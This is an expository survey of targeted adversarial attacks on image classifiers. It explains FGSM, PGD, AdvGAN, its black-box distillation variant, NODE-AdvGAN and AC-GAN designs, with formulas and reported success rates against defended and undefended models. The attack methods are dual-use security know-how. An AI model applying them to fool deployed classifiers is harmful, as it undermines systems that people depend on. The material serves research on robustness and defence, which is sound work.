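# Targeted adversarial examples made with auxiliary classifier GANs (AC-GANs)

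## Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted attacks, and GANs

An auxiliary classifier generative adversarial network (AC-GAN) is an image generator that takes a class label, such as "shoe" or the digit 7, as part of its input. It learns by competing with a second network, which separates real images from generated ones and predicts each image's class. Since 2018, researchers have used AC-GANs, or their class-predicting part, to attack image classifiers. They aim to make targeted adversarial examples, which are images that people see as one class but the classifier assigns to a different class chosen by the attacker.

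The attack tries to make a trained model, the victim classifier $f$, misclassify an image. The source class is the class a person would assign to the image. The target class $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants $f$ to output.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err while looking normal to people. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly. They shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% (the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the figure).

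Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect in deep networks a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the wider idea to work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004.

### The two goals of an attack

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true class and $x'$ the altered version. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, define the two goals as follows, apart from small differences in notation:

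$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$f(x') = t, \ \text{where } t \neq y \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' method pushed the panda photograph away from its true class without aiming for "gibbon" in particular. An untargeted attack on that photograph succeeds if the classifier gives any label except "panda", while a targeted attack with "gibbon" as the target class succeeds only if the label is "gibbon". With ten classes, nine labels satisfy an untargeted attacker and only one satisfies a targeted attacker, which is part of why targeted attacks are harder. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes.

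The attack success rate is the share of examples that meet the attack's goal. Papers differ in what they count, and some also require people to confirm that the image still shows the source class.

Neither goal means much without some such condition, since an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The usual remedy is to limit the perturbation, the change $x' - x$, by a bound $\varepsilon$:

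$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$$

This is the max norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Some papers instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Papers also write $\varepsilon$ on two scales. A bound of 8 on pixel values from 0 to 255 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.03, on values from 0 to 1.

The bound is a proxy for human judgement, since a small enough change should leave the true class the same. The appropriate bound depends on the images. Handwritten digits, for example, are almost purely black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people can easily read them after changes that would be large for a photograph.

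An image that a generator makes from scratch has no original to stay close to. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) therefore drops the limit on distance from an original. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the victim model classify differently. This definition also covers every perturbed example that keeps its true class. Without an original, the attacker can't assume what class an image shows, so Song and colleagues had to ask people what the images showed.

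### Gradient attacks

A classifier's loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly its output for image $x$ fits the label $y$. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while a gradient attack adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step. Its untargeted and targeted forms appear side by side in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019):

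$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The untargeted form moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ to raise the loss for the true class, while the targeted form moves every pixel to lower the loss for the target class. One neural network had an error rate of 89.4% on handwritten digits altered by the untargeted form with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

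Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. A change of $\varepsilon$ may be too small to see, but $n$ is 784 for a small digit image and about 150,000 for a typical colour photograph, so the tiny changes can add up to a large change in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

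Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run at a random point within the bound and repeated the update

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has gone past $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The targeted version again reverses the sign and puts $t$ in place of $y$, a change that Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe for a closely related iterative attack.

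Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment cannot rule out rare adversarial examples with higher loss that gradients fail to find, but PGD has become a common standard of comparison for other attacks.

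### What the attacker can see

FGSM and PGD need the victim model's gradients, which an attacker often cannot get. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals throughout. In a black-box attack, the attacker never sees them and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST calls everything between these extremes grey-box.

Semi-white-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. Xiao and colleagues coined the term for their AdvGAN attack, which trains a generator to produce perturbations. The attacker needs the victim model's internals only while training the generator, which can then perturb any new image without them.

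A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to query the victim repeatedly and use its outputs to work out how to change the image. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The other is to run a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. The resulting examples are useful only if they transfer, meaning they also succeed against the victim.

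Adversarial examples transfer between models often enough to be a threat. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on a different subset of the data. According to NIST, later work linked the strength of transfer to the victim model's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate model's complexity.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, so that it resists them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and FGSM images equal weight in the loss. The error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network remained highly confident in the mistakes it still made. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a general form:

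$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the bound. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice they used PGD for the inner maximum.

Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. Accuracy under attack has since risen. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% under a standard set of attacks with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy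 on unaltered images. NIST describes achieving both robustness and accuracy as an open problem.

A certified defence comes with a proof, normally for particular images, that no perturbation below a given size changes the output. Kolter and Wong's defence, one of the defences that Song and colleagues attacked, could certify 94.2% of MNIST digits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Such a proof holds against every attack within the bound, but it does not cover images that did not start as small changes to certified ones, and AC-GAN attacks can generate such images.

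### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. "Adversarial" here refers to that competition, and an ordinary GAN has no victim classifier. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

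The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training data. The two have opposite objectives. With $\mathbb{E}_x$ as the average over real images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ as the average over latent vectors, $D$ learns to maximise the following sum and $G$ learns to minimise it:

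$$\mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ to increase the sum, using a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and updating $G$ to decrease the second term, using a fresh batch of latent vectors.

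The gradient for $G$ passes through $D$, so it in effect indicates which pixels the generator should change to make its images look more real. A victim classifier with known internals can supply a gradient in the same way, which makes GANs convenient for attackers.

Early in training, $D$ distinguishes $G$'s poor images from real ones so easily that the second term gives $G$ almost no gradient, so in practice $G$ often learns to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The GAN paper proves that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the best generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly, and $D$ then outputs ½ for every image. Real networks have limited capacity, so this guarantee does not apply to them. One known failure is that $G$ maps many latent vectors to the same image, which makes its output less varied.

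A plain GAN offers no control over what it draws. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added that control by feeding a label $y$ to both networks, which changes the sum to

$$\mathbb{E}_x \log D(x \mid y) + \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z \mid y))\big)$$

In a conditional GAN, the discriminator receives an image and a class label $y$, and scores how plausible the image is as an example of that class. "Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets" tested this on handwritten digits, using a generator that took 100 random numbers and a label and produced an image of that digit. An AC-GAN also gives the label to the generator, but its discriminator predicts the label instead of receiving it.

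### The image sets

The experiments repeatedly use six image sets. The bounds in the table are typical max-norm values. Xiao and colleagues used the MNIST bound, Song and colleagues used the SVHN and CelebA bounds, and Bunzel's comparison used the last three.

| Image set | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Typical $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 28 × 28, greyscale | 0.3 |
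| SVHN (Street View House Numbers) | Photographed digits from house numbers | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 0.03 |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces, grouped here as female or male | 2 | 178 × 218 in the aligned version, colour; often cropped and shrunk | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs of a wider range of things | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 |
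| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 in the usual version | Varies; classifiers often take 224 × 224, colour | 4/255 |

Song and colleagues preferred digits and faces to CIFAR-10 because the people checking their images found them less ambiguous to label. Results on MNIST warrant some caution because the digits are simple and the usual bound on perturbation size is about ten times as large as for photographs.

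Researchers have used the AC-GAN idea for targeted attacks in three ways. Song and colleagues trained an AC-GAN normally, then searched for latent vectors that produce images of the source class that the victim classifier assigns to the target class. Others have retrained the generator so that it produces such images without a new search each time. Still others have kept AdvGAN's approach of perturbing existing images and added class prediction to its discriminator.

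## AdvGAN: training a generator to fool a classifier

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. Xiao and colleagues' AdvGAN instead trains a generator, which can then perturb a new image in a single forward pass.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had already trained neural networks to make adversarial examples. Each of their networks takes an image $x$ and returns an altered image $x'$. Training minimises

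$$\beta \, L_2(x', x) + L_2\big(p(x'), \, r(p(x), t)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the victim's list of class probabilities for $x$. The $\beta$ term keeps the altered image close to the original. The other term pulls the victim's output towards $r(p(x), t)$, a reranked copy of its original output. The reranking function $r$ raises the target's probability to 1.5 times the largest one and rescales the list so that it sums to 1. If the victim ranks an image of a 3 as 3, 8, 5 and so on, a network with target 7 aims for the ranking 7, 3, 8, 5. Baluja and Fischer kept the rest of the ranking intact because they expected this to keep the changes to the image small.

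For MNIST they trained ten networks, one for each target digit. They counted an attack as successful when the victim classifier output the target class, and excluded images it already put in that class. Success rates averaged between 62% and 69% at the highest $\beta$ they tried and between 89% and 96% at the lowest, where the digits looked less like the originals. The examples transferred poorly. One set of networks succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other classifiers.

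On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained separate networks for four targets: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. One of the soccer-ball networks added roughly the same ghostly ball to every image. The loss didn't discourage this because it penalised the size of a change but not how artificial it looked. AdvGAN adds a discriminator to penalise changes that look artificial.

### How AdvGAN works

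AdvGAN has three networks: a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and the victim $f$. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size.
2. Adding the two gives the perturbed image $x + G(x)$.
3. The discriminator receives perturbed and unaltered images and learns to tell them apart.
4. The victim classifies $x + G(x)$, and a loss measures how far its output is from the target class.

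The generator learns from the gradients of both the discriminator and the victim, while the victim's weights stay fixed. Unlike an ordinary GAN, AdvGAN has no latent vector, so a trained generator always gives the same perturbation for the same image.

The generator's loss has three parts. The GAN loss is the usual one, with the perturbed image in place of an image made from scratch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big)$$

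The targeted loss is low when the victim assigns the perturbed image to $t$. Here $\ell_f$ is a classification loss, such as the one used to train the victim:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x \, \ell_f(x + G(x), t)$$

The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation. It is zero until the Euclidean length of the perturbation exceeds a chosen value $c$, and then it grows with the excess:

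$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

The full objective is a weighted sum, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises:

$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

The hinge loss discourages large perturbations but does not rule them out, so the experiments also imposed the usual max-norm bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *NODE-AdvGAN* (Xie, Wu and He, 2024), a later extension of the method, enforces such a bound by clipping every value of $G(x)$ that exceeds it.

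### The margin loss

For $\ell_f$, Xiao and colleagues used a loss from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It works on the logits $Z(x')$, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logit is 8 for "3" and 5 for the target "7", and no other class has a logit above 8, the loss is 3. The difference is 0 when the two logits are equal and negative when the logit for "7" is higher. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the attacker wants the target's logit to exceed the others, because the loss stops falling once the margin reaches $\kappa$.

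AdvGAN uses $\kappa = 0$, so the margin loss gives the generator no further gradient for an image once the target class scores highest. After that, only the discriminator and the hinge loss affect the perturbation. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an example made with $\kappa = 0$ is fragile, since a slight further change can undo the misclassification. A larger $\kappa$ also improves transfer.

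Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates. On MNIST, with a random target class for each image, both the margin loss and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, succeeded every time. The margin loss needed smaller changes, with an average Euclidean length of 3.47 against 4.35 in one version of the test. They explain that pixel changes barely affect the target's probability near the original image but strongly affect it near the adversarial one. A weight large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later, and the attack overshoots. The target's logit rises almost linearly between the two images, so a single weight works throughout. AdvGAN also balances its losses with fixed weights, so the same reasoning should apply to it.

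### Results on undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on three MNIST classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the semi-white-box setting, the attack success rate was 97.1% to 98.3% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.7% against a ResNet and 99.3% against a larger Wide ResNet. The attacks were targeted, so success presumably means that the classifier output the target class.

They also removed parts of the loss and measured success on MNIST with the same bound of 0.3:

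| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Targeted loss and a plain penalty on perturbation size | 86.2% |
| Targeted loss and hinge loss, no discriminator | 91.1% |
| Full AdvGAN loss | 98.3% |

The plain penalty resembles Baluja and Fischer's loss. It penalizes every change, however small, while the hinge loss penalizes only changes longer than $c$, which may explain the gain from 86.2% to 91.1%. The further gain from the discriminator is more surprising, since requiring realistic images adds a constraint to the attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's examples succeed more often because they are closer to real images, but they did not test this separately. In Xie and colleagues' untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, by contrast, success rose as they gave the classification loss more weight, while the discriminator and hinge loss mainly kept the images similar to the originals. The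 discriminator's contribution to success may therefore depend on the images and the weights given to the losses.

Speed is a clearer advantage. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to make 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. FGSM runs the victim classifier forwards and backwards for each image, while AdvGAN only runs the generator forwards. These times exclude training the generator, so the advantage grows with the number of images the attacker perturbs.

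To test larger images, Xiao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with 100 images from an ImageNet-compatible set. Each image had a random wrong class as its target. All 100 attacks succeeded with a max-norm bound of 0.01 on the perturbation.

They then showed the original and perturbed versions of these images to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker saw each pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. In 500 choices, workers picked the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give, which shows that people could not spot the perturbations. This is weak evidence that the discriminator helps, because changes this small might be hard to see whatever method produced them, and the study did not compare AdvGAN with another attack.

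### Attacking a black-box classifier

Training the generator requires gradients from the victim classifier. When the victim is a black box, AdvGAN instead uses gradients from a distilled model, a surrogate trained to reproduce the victim's outputs. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of training this surrogate.

In static distillation, the attacker collects images that were not in the victim's training data and submits them to the victim $b$. The attacker then trains the surrogate $f$ to give the same outputs, by minimising the cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}$ between the two:

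$$\min_f \ \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{H}(f(x), b(x))$$

After this, the surrogate stays fixed and the attacker trains AdvGAN against it in the usual way. But the surrogate has learned to match the victim only on ordinary images, so the two models may respond very differently to perturbed ones, and the generator may learn to exploit errors that only the surrogate makes.

Dynamic distillation alternates between two updates:

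1. Train the generator and discriminator for a while against the current surrogate.
2. Submit the generator's perturbed images to the victim, and train the surrogate to match the victim's outputs on both these and the original images.

If a perturbation fools the surrogate but not the victim, the surrogate's next update corrects the disagreement, and the generator must produce a different perturbation. The table lists the success rates for both methods alongside the semi-white-box results.

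| Attack | MNIST A | MNIST B | MNIST C | CIFAR-10 ResNet | CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-white-box | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Black-box, dynamic distillation | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Black-box, static distillation | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

Static distillation came close to dynamic distillation only on model C. The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, which probably helped. A real attacker may not be able to match the victim's architecture so closely. On CIFAR-10, static distillation mostly failed.

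In the dynamic attack, the perturbations still come from a surrogate and have to work on a different model, although Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as independent of transfer. The attacker keeps checking the perturbations against the victim and correcting the surrogate, which requires new queries in every round. The paper does not give the number of queries. A victim that limits or monitors queries would be harder to attack in this way.

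### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

AdvGAN succeeded much less often against classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues trained each of their five classifiers with three defences: FGSM training, the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues, and ensemble training, which adds FGSM examples made against other models. AdvGAN's success rate was 5.6% to 18.7% on the defended MNIST models and 13.9% to 29.5% on the defended CIFAR-10 models.

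The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. The generator trained against the undefended classifier, and its examples were then tested on the defended version, so the tests measured transfer. They give little evidence about an attacker who trains the generator against the defended classifier itself. AdvGAN did better than FGSM and the optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the PGD-trained version of model B, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%.

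Wiyatno and colleagues objected that the defences used only FGSM examples in training, so the results might not carry over to stronger defences. Two of the three defences did use only FGSM examples, but the third was based on PGD.

A public contest gave the attacker more information. In their *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry and colleagues invited attacks on a PGD-trained MNIST network within a max-norm bound of 0.3, and ranked them by how far they lowered the network's accuracy. Any wrong label counted, so the contest measured untargeted success. They kept the network's weights secret but published those of a similar robust network.

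With access to the published network, AdvGAN reduced its accuracy on digits to 88.93%. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, accuracy was 93.66% under PGD and 91.69% under the optimisation attack. AdvGAN reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%, the lowest among the black-box entries. A PGD attack built on three similar robust networks reduced it to 93.54%.

AdvGAN may have beaten PGD partly because PGD was not run thoroughly. After the organisers released the secret network's weights, a single 100-step PGD run reduced its accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 runs from different random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. The best white-box entry by 2021 reduced it to 88.00%. These figures are for a different network from the one AdvGAN reduced to 88.93%, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that AdvGAN was about as strong as a well-run gradient attack.

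### AdvGAN++ and NODE-AdvGAN

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, changed the generator's input to features from the victim classifier's last convolutional layer, together with random noise. The generator outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation. They chose these features because earlier work had found them more vulnerable to adversarial changes than the image itself. Because the attacker needs part of the victim for every new image, AdvGAN++ loses AdvGAN's semi-white-box advantage.

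The reported gains on undefended models are small, from 94.7% to 97.2% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 99.3% to 99.92% on the Wide ResNet. AdvGAN++ also had an easier task, because its attack is untargeted (its loss only lowers the probability of the true class), while the AdvGAN figures come from targeted attacks. The comparison on defended models, where Mangla and colleagues report 20% to 43%, has the same problem.

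NODE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's losses and discriminator but replaces the generator with a neural ordinary differential equation. A small network computes how the image should change at each moment, and the attack applies these changes in five short steps. Xie and colleagues designed it to imitate iterative attacks such as PGD, but it uses a learned rule instead of the gradient step.

In targeted attacks on DenseNet121, a CIFAR-10 classifier, NODE-AdvGAN had an average success rate of 96.9% over the ten target classes, compared with 85.5% for the original AdvGAN. The perturbation bound was 15/255, almost twice the usual 8/255. AdvGAN's success rate ranged from 69.5% to 97.0% depending on the target class, while NODE-AdvGAN's stayed between 91.9% and 98.9%. NODE-AdvGAN took 1.08 seconds for 10,000 images, compared with 0.12 for AdvGAN and 2.60 for FGSM.

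A variant, NODE-AdvGAN-T, trains the generator with a bound of 10/255, tighter than the 15/255 used in the attack. The idea is that a generator limited to smaller changes learns patterns that fool more models. When Xie and colleagues tested the targeted examples on a different classifier, ResNet18, average success was 65.0% for AdvGAN, 82.1% for NODE-AdvGAN and 89.8% for the variant. However, they had chosen the tighter bound by measuring transfer to ResNet18 and the two other classifiers in this test, so the variant's gain may be smaller on classifiers that weren't used to choose it.

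### One generator for each target class

In AdvGAN, the target class $t$ is part of the loss and not an input to the generator, so changing the target means changing the loss and training again. Covering every target takes ten generators on MNIST and 1,000 on ImageNet. The ImageNet test used random targets for its 100 images, but its description does not give the number of generators used. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) names the fixed target and poor scaling to large datasets as the two main problems with such generators. *AI-GAN*, which introduced a later attack, reports that AdvGAN was difficult to train when the target was added to the generator's inputs.

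The discriminator also neither receives nor predicts a class label, and only judges whether an image is unaltered. Xiao and colleagues compared perturbed images with real ones from the source class, to keep the two close. But if training mixes images of all ten digits, a discriminator without labels can learn only what digits look like in general. It would not learn to reject a 3 that had become a convincing 7, so AdvGAN relies on limiting the perturbation size to preserve the source class.

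## How an AC-GAN ties images to class labels

Unlike AdvGAN's discriminator, an AC-GAN's discriminator also predicts an image's class, and that prediction helps train the generator. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) introduced the design in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* as a way to generate better images, not as an attack.

### The source loss and the class loss

The generator takes a latent vector $z$ and a class label $y$, and outputs an image $G(z, y)$. The discriminator receives an image without its label. It returns the probability that the image is real and a probability for each class. The auxiliary classifier, or class head, is the part that outputs the class probabilities. It usually shares most of its layers with the rest of the discriminator. In Odena and colleagues' ImageNet models, which covered ten classes each, the discriminator's last layer had 11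 outputs, ten for the classes and one for real or fake.

Training uses a source loss $L_S$ and a class loss $L_C$. Both are log-probabilities of the correct answer, so despite the name "loss", higher values mean better predictions:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{real} \mid X_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{fake} \mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

$$L_C = \mathbb{E}[\log P(C = y \mid X_{\text{real}})] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(C = y \mid X_{\text{fake}})]$$

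The discriminator maximises $L_S + L_C$ and the generator maximises $L_C - L_S$. The two networks are therefore trained against each other on whether images look real, but both are trained to raise $L_C$.

For example, suppose the generator receives the label "3", and the discriminator gives the resulting image a 40% chance of being real and a 70% chance of being a 3. The generator can affect only the terms for generated images, and in natural logarithms this image adds $\log 0.7 = -0.36$ to $L_C$ and $\log 0.6 = -0.51$ to $L_S$. The generator's objective for the image is $-0.36 + 0.51 = 0.15$, or equivalently a loss of $-0.15$.

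Now suppose the generator produces a plainer 3, which the discriminator gives a 30% chance of being real and a 95% chance of being a 3. The objective rises to $-0.05 + 0.36 = 0.31$, although the discriminator rates the image less likely to be real. The generator in an AC-GAN can therefore raise its objective by making an image less realistic but easier to classify.

The label and the latent vector $z$ control different aspects of the image. When Odena and colleagues kept $z$ fixed and varied the label across eight kinds of bird, the species changed but the bird's position and the background stayed much the same. An attacker can therefore fix the label and vary $z$ to get different images of one class.

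### How it differs from a conditional GAN

Suppose the generator receives the label "3" but produces a realistic 7. In Mirza and Osindero's conditional GAN, the discriminator should give the image a low score because it does not match the label. An AC-GAN's discriminator does not receive the label as input, so it should rate the image as real and classify it as a 7. The class loss then penalises the generator for producing the wrong digit.

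Both designs let the user choose the class of a generated image, but only the AC-GAN also produces a classifier, which an attacker can reuse after training.

### The Wasserstein version

Song and colleagues attacked classifiers with a Wasserstein AC-GAN. In this version, the discriminator outputs a score $d(x)$ with no upper or lower limit, instead of a probability, and training pushes the score up for real images and down for generated ones. With $c(y \mid x)$ as the class head's probability for label $y$, the discriminator and class head minimise

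$$\mathbb{E}[d(G(z,y))] - \mathbb{E}[d(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log c(y \mid x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla_{\tilde{x}} d(\tilde{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

and the generator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[d(G(z,y)) + \log c(y \mid G(z,y))\big]$$

Song and colleagues print the generator's class term with the opposite sign. This is presumably a misprint, because the printed sign would train the generator to make images of the wrong class.

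The last term of the discriminator's loss is the gradient penalty. Each $\tilde{x}$ is a random point on a straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty keeps the slope of the score near 1 at these points, so the score doesn't change too sharply between similar images. Earlier Wasserstein GANs limited the discriminator's weights instead. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) reported faster training and better images with the penalty. Song and colleagues largely copied their AC-GAN's architecture from that paper.

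Their class head also learns only from real images, whereas Odena and colleagues trained theirs on both real and generated ones. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes the real-only version as common practice because it is more stable.

### Low variety and unstable training

AC-GANs work best with few classes. To cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs on ten classes each. To measure variety, they scored the similarity of 100 random pairs of images within each class from 0 to 1. The average was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. In 847 classes, the generated images were more varied than the least varied class of real images, which scored 0.25. When they trained a single model on more classes, up to 100, similarity soon rose above 0.25, and they had no well-supported explanation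 for this.

Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, trained one AC-GAN on all 1,000 classes. It could generate only one image for most classes. Training also collapsed before the planned 450,000 steps, so they reported results from step 80,000, when the model was at its best.

Miyato and Koyama suggested that the class head encourages the generator to make images that are easy to classify. Their scores fit this explanation. The Inception score is high when a separate classifier can confidently recognise the images, and the AC-GAN scored 28.5 against 21.1 for an ordinary conditional GAN. Intra-FID measures how far the generated images of each class are from the real ones, including in how varied they are. Lower is better, and the AC-GAN did far worse, with 260.0 against 141.2. Miyato and Koyama's design, a conditional GAN that combines the label with the image features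 in a different way, had an Inception score of 29.7 and an intra-FID of 103.1.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed the effect in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* using two classes of digits. One class had equal numbers of 0s and 1s, and the other had equal numbers of 0s and 2s. Half of the digits were 0s, which could belong to either class. Even an ideal class head can only give a 0 a 50% chance of belonging to each class, so a 0 adds $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ to the generator's objective, while a clear 1 or 2 barely lowers it. As the researchers increased the weight of the class loss, the AC-GAN generated fewer 0s.

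They also proved that this can happen even when the generated images as a whole match the real ones. The class loss is best when the generator draws each image only under its most likely label. If an ambiguous digit is a 1 with 60% probability and a 7 with 40%, a generator that matched the real data would sometimes draw it under each label, but the class loss is better if the generator draws it only under the label 1.

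TAC-GAN adds a second classifier that learns only from generated images, and trains the generator to make that classifier's task harder. This offsets the AC-GAN's pressure towards easily classified images. In the digit experiment, the share of 0s stayed close to half at every weight.

### ADC-GAN

Hou and colleagues worked out what the class loss asks of the generator when the class head is as accurate as possible. Write $p$ for the density of the real data and $q$ for that of the generated data, over images $x$ and labels $y$. The generator then minimises

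$$\text{KL}\big[q(x,y), \, p(x,y)\big] - \text{KL}\big[q(x), \, p(x)\big] + H_q(y \mid x)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term works as intended, since it is zero when the generated images and labels match the real ones. But the second term has a minus sign, so it pushes the overall distribution of generated images away from that of real images. The entropy $H_q(y \mid x)$ is lowest when the class of every image is certain, so minimising it removes ambiguous images. TAC-GAN cancels the entropy term but keeps the second term.

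Hou and colleagues trace both faults to the fact that the class head cannot distinguish real images from generated ones. Even when the generator matches the real data perfectly, the class loss still pushes it towards clearer examples of each class. Training the class head on generated images as well, as Odena and colleagues did, does not solve the problem.

ADC-GAN doubles the number of classes. For digits, the class head chooses among 20 labels, such as "real 3" and "generated 3". The generator maximises the log-probability of "real 3" minus that of "generated 3". With the best possible class head, this difference equals

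$$\log \frac{p(x, y)}{q(x, y)}$$

If the generator produces one easy image of a 3 far more often than it occurs in the real data, $q$ exceeds $p$ and the objective falls. Hou and colleagues proved that, in theory, this class loss is enough to make the generated images and labels match the real ones without the usual real-or-fake loss.

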